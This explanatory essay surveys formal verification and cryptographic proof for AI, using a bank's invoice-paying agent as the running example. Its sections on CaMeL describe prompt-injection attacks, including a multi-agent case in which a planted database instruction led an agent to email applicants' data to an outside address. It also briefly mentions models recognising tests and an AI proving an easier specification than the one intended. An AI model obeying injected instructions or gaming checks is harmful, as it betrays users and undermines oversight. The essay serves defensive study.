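Verification tools can also be wrong. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, vibecheck, came from a team at Stony Brook University that built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Its high placing is some evidence that it works, but a customer relying on a single proof would want more. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) point out that verification tools are complex and may contain bugs that make them unsound. A tool can reduce this risk by writing out its proof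 for a separate, reliable program to check. Kaulen and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require this. The competition already includes problems with hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reports a proof for one of them probably has a bug.

A successful proof for a region also rules out any backdoor trigger inside it, even one that no feasible test could detect. But the regions are often very small. For the vision transformers, the region only includes changes of at most 1/255 of each input value's full range. These transformers have only two or three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

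Dolcetti and colleagues contrast language models, which can have hundreds of billions of weights, with competition networks, which they say have up to a few million. The competition figure is too low, since VGGNet16, one of the competition networks, has 138 million, but the largest language models are still more than a thousand times larger. A bank could reasonably ask for proofs about a small fraud-scoring network, but it shouldn't expect them for the language model that reads its invoices.

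### Proofs use real numbers, computers round

The proof about the invoice matcher used real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of each operation, and the order of the operations can change the answer. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A large network performs billions of operations, and different chips may carry them out in different orders.

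This caused problems in the 2025 competition, when Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance for error and once with a tolerance of one in a million. With the tolerance, they marked 437 of SobolBox's answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, up from 55 without it. For another tool, NNV, the count rose from 0 to 19.

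A tolerance can also change the problem. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool might prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the slightly looser version, and both would be right. Their 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the region. If its output breaks the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit this is a compromise, because the program they use to check counterexamples also rounds.

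A wide margin is the best protection against rounding errors. The invoice matcher's output is always at least 0.1 in the original square, and rounding in so short a calculation is far too small to matter. If the margin were a billionth, a proof in real numbers would guarantee little about the network on a 32-bit machine. A tool can also include rounding errors in its bounds, and PyRAT's developers claim that it does this for calculations on ordinary processors. If the vendor compresses the weights to save money, the result is a different network that needs a new proof.

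### Certificates with a small chance of error

Randomised smoothing avoids much of the cost of exact proof by accepting a small chance of error. It replaces the network with a smoothed version that makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the original network gives the same answer to a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed version gives that answer for every input within a distance of

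R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the curve below it. This works because moving the input a short way moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the cloud still covers the same inputs and the majority cannot change.

Sampling can give a lower limit for p, though not its exact value. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the rule of three puts p at 99.7% or more with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.25, R is then about 0.69. Using 100,000 copies raises R only to about 1.0, even if they all get the same answer.

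This certificate is stronger than an ordinary test result in one important way, because its 5% chance of error comes from noise that the tester chose and does not depend on next year's invoices resembling last year's. The tester can reduce that chance by drawing more copies. But the certificate does not cover the original network without the noise, and running the network thousands of times for every decision takes a lot of computation. Like noise meant to disable a backdoor, the method works poorly on account numbers.

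Some competition tools offer other probabilistic guarantees. NNV's developers use conformal prediction because it scales better to large networks than their exact methods. It calculates limits from a sample of the network's outputs.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A proof can also cover a model's accuracy over a whole set of inputs, rather than its stability around one input. Suppose a model must pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running it on all 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs would establish its exact accuracy. But each extra number in the input multiplies the work by 64, so this method soon becomes impractical.

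In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten such proofs by first studying a model's weights and internal activity to work out how it produces its answers. This kind of study is called mechanistic interpretability. The researchers trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of K numbers. Each transformer had a single layer containing only attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output.

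A model trained to output the largest number in a list plausibly works by attending most to that number and copying it to the output. A proof might show from the weights that a larger number always gets sufficiently more attention than a smaller one, and that the copying works. Together, these would show that the model is right on whole families of inputs without running it on any of them. The result is a guaranteed lower bound, such as "the model is right on at least 90% of inputs", rather than an estimate from a sample.

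Proofs trade length against the strength of the bound. Running the model on every input gives the best bound but the longest proof, while a short proof based on a poor explanation of the model may guarantee almost nothing. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better allows shorter proofs. They also found that they could use the strength of the bound to judge how faithful an explanation was. However, they could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about what attention copies to the output.

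The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, the small differences between the explanation and the real weights that follow no known pattern. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way. Suppose there are 1,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 0.3 in either direction, but if nothing is known about the signs, a proof has to allow for 10. In a deeper network, such errors could pass from layer to layer until the bound is worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing some worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case, which might help but would give up the certainty of proof.

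Later work has treated compact proofs as a way to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes a model's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. The paper groups work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) under the same method. Testing explanations may well be the best use of compact proofs for now. A good bound is evidence that an explanation has captured something real about a small model, but Gross and colleagues left larger models and more complex tasks to future work.

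### Why "harmless" is harder to prove than "stable"

Most of the image problems in the competition involve checking whether a network's classification stays the same when the image changes slightly. This is convenient because the check requires only the network's classification of the original image, not the correct label. A network that classifies a cat as a dog can therefore pass if it makes the same mistake for every slightly changed version of the image.

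Harmlessness depends on facts outside the network. The same output, an instruction to pay £40,000 to a new account, may be correct if a supplier has changed banks and disastrous if a fraudster has written to the bank in the supplier's name. A proof of harmlessness would therefore need a mathematical description of both the network and the circumstances that make a payment wrong. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI, which aims to prove systems safe relative to a model of the world, would have to supply the description of those circumstances.

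Dolcetti and colleagues note that properties are harder to define for models that generate content than for models that classify inputs. One workaround is to use a second network to evaluate the first one's output. In an example from the competition, one network generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the picture. The tools have to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Even if they succeed, the vehicle may look much nearer or farther away to a person, because the proof relies on the second network's estimate. A proof that a harm detector always gives an agent's messages a low score would have the same weakness.

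Text poses another problem because it has no obvious equivalent of changing every pixel slightly. The closest the competition comes to language is a sentence filter. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to decide whether the sentence belongs to a certain class, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting sets of numbers. The tools try to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

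This is a sensible way to turn a claim about meaning into one that a tool can check. But the proof begins only after the language model has converted the sentence, so it doesn't cover mistakes in the conversion. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, and someone who wanted to get past the filter would look for one that does.

### An argument that alignment cannot be verified

Some researchers think the difficulty goes deeper than scale and definitions. Agarwal's preprint argues for a general limit on verifying alignment, meaning that a system reliably pursues the objectives people intended. The title and claims changed between versions. In the March 2026 version, Agarwal argues that no verification procedure can have all three of these qualities:

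- soundness, meaning that it never certifies a misaligned system;
- generality, meaning that it covers every possible input, and in the proofs also that it never rejects an aligned system;
- tractability, meaning that it stays efficient as systems get larger.

According to Agarwal, a verification procedure can have any two of three properties, but not all three: it can be sound, general or tractable. Verification is NP-hard even for simple networks, so a sound and general procedure cannot be tractable. For some idealised transformers, with unlimited precision or unlimited room for written reasoning, Agarwal argues that no procedure can work at all.

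The argument that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be general concerns a network's internal structure. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but leaves every output the same. Agarwal argues that a sound procedure must give both networks the same verdict, even though one might be aligned and the other not. Finally, a general and tractable procedure cannot be sound because it has time to examine only a finite number of inputs, and two systems might agree on all of those but differ elsewhere.

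The result depends on four main conditions. Alignment must be a non-trivial property of what a system computes. Two networks that give the same output for every input must be able to differ in alignment. The set of inputs must be unlimited, and the procedure must rely on a finite number of evaluations. Agarwal says that dropping any of these conditions weakens the result.

The second condition is hard to accept. Two payments agents that give the same output for every possible input will send the same payments in every situation, so it is unclear how only one could be misaligned. Agarwal's evidence mostly concerns systems that behaved alike in training but differently later, which means they do differ on some inputs. For example, some game-playing agents learned to run to the end of a level instead of to the coin that was always there in training. The second condition also seems to conflict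 with the first, because two networks that compute the same thing must share every property of what they compute.

The argument about finite evidence works against procedures that only test inputs, but much less well against those that examine the weights. The calculation for the invoice matcher covered all the infinitely many points in the square in a few steps. Agarwal's construction makes two systems agree on the inputs tested, but it doesn't show that their weights would look the same.

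The argument from computational hardness is much stronger. Agarwal acknowledges that the individual barriers were already known and presents the unified framework as the contribution. Even if parts of the theorem fail, the practical advice is good that anyone who claims a guarantee should say what they gave up to get it. Complete verification tools may take too long, a proof about a region doesn't cover anything outside it, and a statistical test always has some chance of being wrong.

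### Systems designed to be provable

The claim that no procedure can work at all for some transformers comes from Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. Suppose a payments agent first runs an arbitrary program P and then, if P finishes, pays an unapproved account. The agent is safe only if P runs forever. A perfect safety checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

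Rice's theorem rules out a checker that can decide for every program whether it is safe, but it allows one that proves some programs safe and answers "unknown" for the rest. If "safe" means never paying an unapproved account, an agent that refuses every payment is obviously safe, and so is one that can choose only from a fixed list of approved accounts. A bank needs a proof about the agent it plans to use, not a method that works for all agents. If the checker answers "unknown", the bank can refuse to connect the agent.

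Rice's theorem does not apply to a model with fixed precision and a maximum input and output length, because such a model has a finite number of possible inputs and outputs. In practice, though, nobody could check every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

Designers can avoid many hard cases by choosing systems that suit the available proof methods. One of the competition's test sets uses the same network design trained in three ways, two of them intended to make verification easier. Another uses networks whose structure allows fast verification. This approach can extend to safety certificates for control systems, where the property has to hold in every state within the set limits and not just near a few examples, although these networks have at most six inputs.

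Dolcetti and colleagues cite research which found that training a network for provability improved its guaranteed accuracy under attack but drastically reduced its accuracy on ordinary inputs. This loss may be acceptable for a fraud filter that sends doubtful cases to a clerk, as long as the clerk can keep up. They also point out that a slow proof may be worthwhile because it is needed only once for each version of a model. A vendor that changes the weights every month would need a new proof every month.

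## What can be proved about the software that surrounds a model?

The bank can avoid proving anything about the weights if it treats the language model as untrusted. It assumes that the model may request any payment, and seeks a proof that the software between the model and the money will carry out only certain requests. The vendor can then change the weights every month without a new proof, and the code to verify is far smaller than the model. Researchers call a program that stands between an AI system and its actions a gatekeeper.

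### The payment rule as an invariant

An invariant is a property that holds when a system starts and still holds after every step the system takes. The bank's invariant is that every payment in the ledger went to an account that was on the approved list when the payment was made. In symbols, if L(t) is the list at time t, then account(p) ∈ L(time(p)) for every payment p in the ledger. A short program can enforce this, together with the daily ceiling:

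```
pay(account, amount):
    while holding the lock on the ledger and the approved list:
        if account is not on the approved list, reject
        if paid_today + amount > daily_ceiling, reject
        transfer amount to account
        add amount to paid_today
```

The proof starts with an empty ledger, which contains no payments, so the invariant holds. Now suppose it holds before a given step. A step that is not a payment leaves the payments in the ledger unchanged. A payment must come from this program, which reaches the transfer line only after finding the account on the list, and the lock prevents anyone from changing the list in between. The invariant therefore holds after that step too, and so after any number of steps, even if the agent misread the invoice or is obeying a fraudster.

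Programmers can easily forget the lock. Suppose the ceiling is £25 million, the bank has paid £24 million today, and two instructions for £800,000 each arrive at the same moment. Without the lock, the software could check each one against the £24 million total and approve both, and the bank would pay £25.6 million. Tests might never produce that timing, but anyone trying to prove that the ceiling holds without the lock could not complete the proof, because of this case.

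The ceiling also lets the bank calculate its maximum loss without estimating how often the model fails. If clerks always catch a misbehaving agent within three days, the agent can misdirect at most £75 million. That is a large loss, but the bank can't set the ceiling below £20 million because it pays 20,000 invoices a day at an average of £1,000. A separate ceiling for each supplier would reduce the possible loss but block more legitimate payments.

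The proof leaves several things open:

- The list may be wrong. If a fraudster persuades a clerk to add an account, the program will approve payments to it.
- A payment to an approved account can still do harm. The agent might pay an invoice twice, or pay ten times what the bank owes.
- Money may leave by another route, such as the older interface that bypasses the check.
- The invariant covers only payments, so the agent could still email the bank's records to a stranger.
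- The compiler, the operating system and the processor may not run the program as written.

More rules would close some of these gaps. For example, the bank could require that each invoice number be paid only once and that no payment exceed its purchase order.

### Verified systems in use

The operating system matters because a compromised agent on the same machine might overwrite the checking program in memory. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009 its developers published a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code always do what an abstract specification requires. They assumed that the compiler, the kernel's hand-written assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. Later proofs removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors.

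DARPA, the American defence research agency, used seL4 and other verified components in its HACMS programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the plan for a British research programme, reports that these components withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The attacks were behavioural tests, and they are useful evidence because they could have exposed a false assumption in the proofs. Such assumptions sometimes fail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

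Amazon's Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what, is closer to the bank's approved list. Its developers proved that Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding something always overrides a rule permitting it. These proofs apply to a mathematical model of Cedar. The developers check the production code against that model by running both on huge numbers of random requests, so the guarantee depends partly on testing. Cedar also enforces whatever rules a customer writes, including bad ones.

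### Keeping an invoice from giving orders

Even with the payment rule, an attacker can still steer the agent by hiding instructions in the notes field of an invoice. Hiding instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection. CaMeL, a design from 2025, limits what those instructions can do by splitting the agent in two. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

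Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay Acme's March invoice. A privileged model receives the clerk's request and a description of the available tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up Acme's account and pays. A second, quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the amount, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before each use of a tool. If the invoice contains an instruction to email the bank's records to a stranger, the agent does not send the email, because the model that wrote the program never received the instruction and the program has no email step.

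The hidden text can still corrupt the data. The quarantined model might return £90,000 instead of £9,000, or the fraudster's account instead of Acme's. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL's policies can block. The bank's policy would require account numbers to come from the approved list, not the invoice. The amount is harder to protect because it has to come from the invoice. False data can also affect which of the plan's existing branches is followed. If the plan pays early whenever a supplier offers a discount, a fake discount will bring the payment forward.

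CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. They had planted an instruction in the applications database to send the data to an outside email address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both kept to their plans. But the agent in charge pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

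A bank with one agent that reads invoices and another that pays them could have the same problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the problem affects every hierarchy of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data. To fix it, they send instructions and data between agents separately and use an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing a tool's output.

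They tested this on an extended version of AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with the new design. With 949 attacks per model, the rule of three puts the upper limit on each model's attack success rate under the new design at about 0.3%, and only for attacks like these. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so its results can't distinguish the designs. The interpreter's rule is a better reason to trust the new design than these results, provided the interpreter is correct.

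*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tries to remove that last condition by running an agent on a formally verified interpreter. The paper reports that a comparison with CaMeL exposed holes in CaMeL's defences, and that some kinds of task were possible only with weaker defences. However, the paper's programming language makes the programmer state each exception explicitly.

### What the restrictions cost

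An agent under strict rules completes fewer tasks. Three other papers measured this effect on AgentDojo. *SPA* (2026) tests information-flow control, which labels data by trust level and restricts where data at each level can go. *Bounded Agents* (2026) limits the authority one agent can delegate to another. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares an information-flow policy with a looser one based on where data came from. The paper's baseline is a simple filter in which a model reads the user's request and picks the tools the agent may use.

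| Restriction | Task success |
|---|---|
| CaMeL in every agent (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 21.6 points lower on average, 13.4 lower for the two strongest models |
| Information-flow control (*SPA*) | 29.0%, down from 53.0% |
| Limits on delegation (*Bounded Agents*) | 13.9 points lower in the strict version, 8.6 lower in the interactive one |
| Information-flow policy (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*) | 33.2%, compared with 83.7% for the tool filter alone |
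| Data-origin policy (same paper) | 62.5%, compared with 83.7% for the tool filter alone |

Comparing the rows doesn't show which design is better, because the models differ and the CaMeL figures come from a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. On that benchmark, the extra protection between agents lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. Better models may therefore lose less performance under these restrictions.

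The loss of task success in *SPA* looks particularly large for the protection gained. Without information-flow control, only four attacks succeeded, all of them in banking. Adding it stopped those four but lowered task success by 24 points. About 53% of attempts ended in a rejection, typically because the plan used untrusted data in a tool that required trusted data. Paying an invoice does this, since the amount comes from a document that a stranger wrote. The bank could make an exception for amounts that match a purchase order, but it would then have to specify and implement that exception correctly.

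If the bank's work resembled the benchmarks, a fall of 8.6 points would send about 1,700 more invoices a day to its clerks, and a fall of 24 points about 4,800. The actual numbers are probably lower because invoices vary less than benchmark tasks, and the bank can write its rules around them.

Permission rules of this kind do not stop some attacks. *Bounded Agents* found 14 cases in which the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as a change to a scheduled transaction. A rule that lets the agent make the user's change also lets it make the attacker's. The harmful payment to an approved account poses the same problem. Preventing these attacks requires rules that cover the effects of an action as well as the action itself.

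### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general framework for such rules, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

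The guarantee has to be quantitative. A proof that the system never violates the specification is the strongest kind, but an upper limit on the probability of a violation also counts, as does an estimate that would converge on such a limit given enough computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone can't justify high confidence in dangerous systems, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

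The payment program needs only a very small world model, covering the ledger and the list, but a specification such as "no fraudster receives the bank's money" needs a model of people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case, rather than trying to predict human behaviour precisely. The bank could assume that a fraudster can write any invoice or email but can't answer calls to the phone number it already has on file for the supplier. If the bank confirms every new account by calling that number, and the supplier answers honestly, the bank can prove that no forged email will get a fraudster's account onto the list. The guarantee no longer holds if a fraudster takes over the supplier's phone line, because the proof assumes that this can't happen.

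The world model can also include a chance of being wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

Suppose each payment is a step and the model is wrong about at most one payment in 10,000. Over a day of 20,000 payments, the formula guarantees only about a 14% chance that nothing goes wrong. If the model is wrong about at most one payment in 10 million, the figure is 99.8%. To justify believing the lower error rate, by the rule of three, the bank would have to check the model against about 30 million real payments and find no errors, which would take more than four years.

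### Does the difficulty just move?

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected to the whole framework in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. He is not opposed to formal methods, and maintains a popular software-testing tool that can also verify some programs.

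*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

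Dickson expects biology to be much harder. Some supporters of formal verification want machines that make DNA to come with proofs that they can't produce anything dangerous. Dickson thinks predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

Ammann replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that something with a melting point of 60 degrees won't melt. For viruses, she would check whether any protein in the virus could get it into a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect anyone, and nobody has to simulate a body. This test would also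 reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that a full system built on it is beyond current abilities.

She would also monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler backup when events depart from the model. Monitoring seems useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring can show when the model has failed. A commenter on her post disagreed, calling it "entirely pointless" if there really is a guarantee. In one design she describes, the advanced system stays in control only while the backup could still restore safety. The bank could do something similar by holding each payment for a day before it becomes final.

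A clever AI system could also hide something harmful inside an output that passes every check. Ammann proposes proving that only one output is acceptable, so that the system can only give that output or decline. For example, if the purchase order fixes the account, the amount and the reference, the agent can only pay or hold the invoice. This is very safe, but a much simpler program could do almost everything the agent is still allowed to do.

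Dalrymple and colleagues give a more ambitious reply, arguing that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a proof of safety has to cover every route an attacker could take, while the attacker needs to understand only one that works. A model inside an AI system may also be accurate without people being able to read and check it.

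They are more convincing when they point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds's threat modelling also makes its assumptions explicit. A proof adds certainty about the steps between the assumptions and the conclusion. That certainty is very useful for ledger software, where those steps are long and easy to get wrong, but much less useful for fraud, where nearly all the doubt is about the assumptions.

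Dickson somewhat overstates the proposal by treating it mostly as a promise of zero failures, when it also allows probabilistic limits. But the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Ammann thinks the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. By that standard, the bank should use it for the payment program but not for judging whether a supplier is honest.

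### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest test of these ideas described in the sources is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple designed it and Ammann now directs it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful systems should act only through gatekeepers. ARIA set aside £18 million for a team that would train AI models to do the modelling and proving.

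ARIA cancelled that award in late 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each new leading model had been more capable than he expected, so companies would probably soon develop the abilities he had planned to fund. He had come to think ARIA would more likely than not choose no team. ARIA redirected the money to tools that any AI model could use to write and check specifications and proofs.

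ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems controlled by software and moved its focus to cybersecurity. Ammann's 2026 plan attributes the overall change to AI advancing faster than expected and an international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. The programme would try to make society more resilient instead. Cybersecurity was urgent because AI was making attackers more capable, and HACMS had already shown that verified software could resist attack. Dalrymple added that results come faster in information technology. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between parts of the power grid, water systems and air traffic control.

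The change moved the programme's first demonstrations to software, where the world-model objection is weakest and where Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both think formal verification is useful. ARIA did not give that objection as a reason for the change, so the change doesn't show that the critics were right.

### Proofs written by AI

The new plan depends on AI making proofs much less work to produce. The proofs for systems like seL4 took people great effort, and Ammann notes that this effort has scaled badly as systems grow. An AI system is a good candidate for the work because nobody has to trust it. A separate checker can test every step of a proof, as with proofs about neural networks, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for the checker. Dalrymple expects such a checker to be harder to game than ordinary software tests, because a proof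 has to cover every case.

The evidence that AI can do this for large programs is still mostly indirect. Ammann's reply to the critics cites a rise in AI scores from 26% to 63% in one year on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems with machine-checked answers. Those scores are old, and they concern competition mathematics, which is tidier than software. Her 2026 plan cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. This shows that AI can write a lot of code, but the task did not require a proof. ARIA treats the matter as open. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA used a funding call that closed in July 2026 to ask which security-critical systems people could now verify with AI's help. It offered money to teams that would build verified components and to teams that would attack them.

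If AI writes the code and the proof, and a checker confirms that they fit together, people still have to read the specification. A checker can't tell whether the bank proved the right thing. Compare two statements that an AI system might prove about the payment program:

1. If the check accepts a payment, the account is on the approved list.
2. If the ledger makes a payment, the account is on the approved list.

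The first statement would be true even if the ledger ignored the check. A tired reviewer could easily miss the difference, and an AI system under pressure to produce a proof might prove the easier statement instead. The definition of "approved list" needs the same care, because the list might include suppliers that the bank stopped using years ago.

Ammann therefore wants tools that help people find such mistakes, for example by producing surprising cases that a specification allows. The bank could ask an AI system for a payment that satisfies every rule but that a clerk would refuse. Each one would show the bank a rule to add, although failing to find any would not prove the rules complete.

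Dickson's last objection is that the bank also has to know that the proof is about the program it is using. This is easy for the payment check, because the bank can compile the verified code and install it in its own ledger, but it can't do that with the software on the vendor's servers.

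## What can cryptography prove about how a model was trained and run?

The bank cannot install its own software on the vendor's servers, but it can ask the vendor for a zero-knowledge proof that the audited model produced each payment instruction. The proof is useful only if checking it takes much less computation than running the model again.

### Checking a product without repeating it

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test, published in 1977, can check a claimed product C with about 3n² multiplications. The checker picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is the true product, the two answers agree.

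For example, let A = [[1,2],[3,4]], B = [[5,6],[7,8]], C = [[19,22],[43,50]] and r = (1,2). Then

Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23),

A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143),

Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143).

If C contained 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (63, 145) and the test would fail. The test saves nothing on matrices this small, but for n = 4,096 it needs about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

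Some choices of r can miss an error. With r = (1,0), the second column of C has no effect, so the wrong 51 passes. A cheat who knew in advance that r would be (1,2) could pass the check with a false bottom row of 45 and 49, because 45 + 2 × 49 = 143. The checker therefore has to choose r at random after seeing C.

Cryptographers do this arithmetic in a finite field, which for a prime number p can be the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with results wrapping around at p. In the field of seven elements, 5 + 4 is 2. If C is wrong, at least one row of AB − C contains a non-zero error. The test misses that row only if its errors, each multiplied by the matching entry of r, add up to zero. For any given values of the other entries of r, the sum is zero for only one of the p possible values of the entry that multiplies the non-zero error. A false product therefore passes with probability at most 1/p.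 Proof systems often use a p of around 2^255, which makes this probability negligible.

### Checking numbers that the bank cannot see

Freivalds' test requires the verifier to have A, B and C, but the bank doesn't have the weights. A zero-knowledge system has the prover commit to the hidden matrices, then reduces the claim about them to a few numbers that the prover can either reveal safely or prove correct without revealing.

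In the same example, the verifier picks two random numbers, say u = 2 and v = 3. It combines the rows of A in the proportions 1 − u and u, which gives −(1,2) + 2(3,4) = (5,6), and the columns of B in the proportions 1 − v and v, which gives −2(5,7) + 3(6,8) = (8,10). Multiplying these gives 5·8 + 6·10 = 100. Combining the entries of C using both sets of proportions gives 2·19 − 3·22 − 4·43 + 6·50, which is also 100. If C had 51 in place of 50, this second result would be 106 and would not match.

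In a real model, the sum 5·8 + 6·10 would have thousands of terms. The sumcheck protocol spares the verifier from adding them up. The prover sends a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 are the two terms, here

g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².

The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, then picks another random number, say k = 4, where g(4) = 144. The prover then only has to show that the committed matrices give 9 and 16 at this point, since 9·16 = 144. A prover who had claimed 106 would have needed a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree two agree at most at two values of k. For a sum of 4,096 terms, the parties repeat the step 12 times, halving the number of terms each time.

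*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses sumcheck for all the matrix products in a fine-tuning step. Its commitments let the prover prove the value of a hidden polynomial at one point without revealing the rest. The prover can also work alone by taking its "random" numbers from a hash of everything it has sent so far, because it cannot control the hash's output in practice. The vendor could then attach the proof to a payment instruction, and the bank could check it at any time.

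### A proof of inference, layer by layer

Inference is the use of a trained model to produce an output. Zhaohui Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves it one layer at a time:

1. The vendor publishes a single hash that fixes all the weights and allows separate proofs about any part of them.
2. The vendor runs the model on the invoice and commits to the numbers that pass from each layer to the next.
3. For each layer, the vendor proves that the output follows from the input and from the weights under the published hash.
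4. The bank checks that the hash is the one from the audit, that every layer's proof is valid, that each layer's committed output is the next layer's committed input, and that the last commitment matches the answer it received.

Splitting the work uses less memory and lets the vendor prove all the layers in parallel on separate machines. For a model with 32 layers, Wang puts the chance that a false answer passes at about 3 in 10^37. This assumes the programmers translated each layer into equations correctly, and a missing equation in the proving software is a far more plausible way for a false answer to pass.

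NanoZK hides the weights from the bank, but the vendor still reads the invoice. Hiding the invoice from the vendor would require computing on encrypted data, a separate technique.

The proof also covers only the scores the model gives each possible next token. Many services then draw a token at random, favouring those with higher scores. A dishonest vendor could redraw until the agent named the account the vendor wanted, and the proof would be valid each time. The bank could prevent this by requiring the agent always to take the highest-scoring token. Alternatively, it could supply the random numbers itself after the vendor has committed to the weights, and require the proof to cover the draw.

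### Why rounding and softmax are expensive

A finite field has exact addition, multiplication and division, but no decimals, no exponentials and no useful notion of one number being larger than another. Provers therefore scale decimals up to whole numbers, for example by storing 0.75 as 49,152, which is 0.75 times 2^16. Multiplying two such numbers makes the result 2^16 times too large, so the prover has to divide and round. To prove the rounding correct, it supplies the quotient and the remainder and shows that the remainder is between 0 and 65,535.

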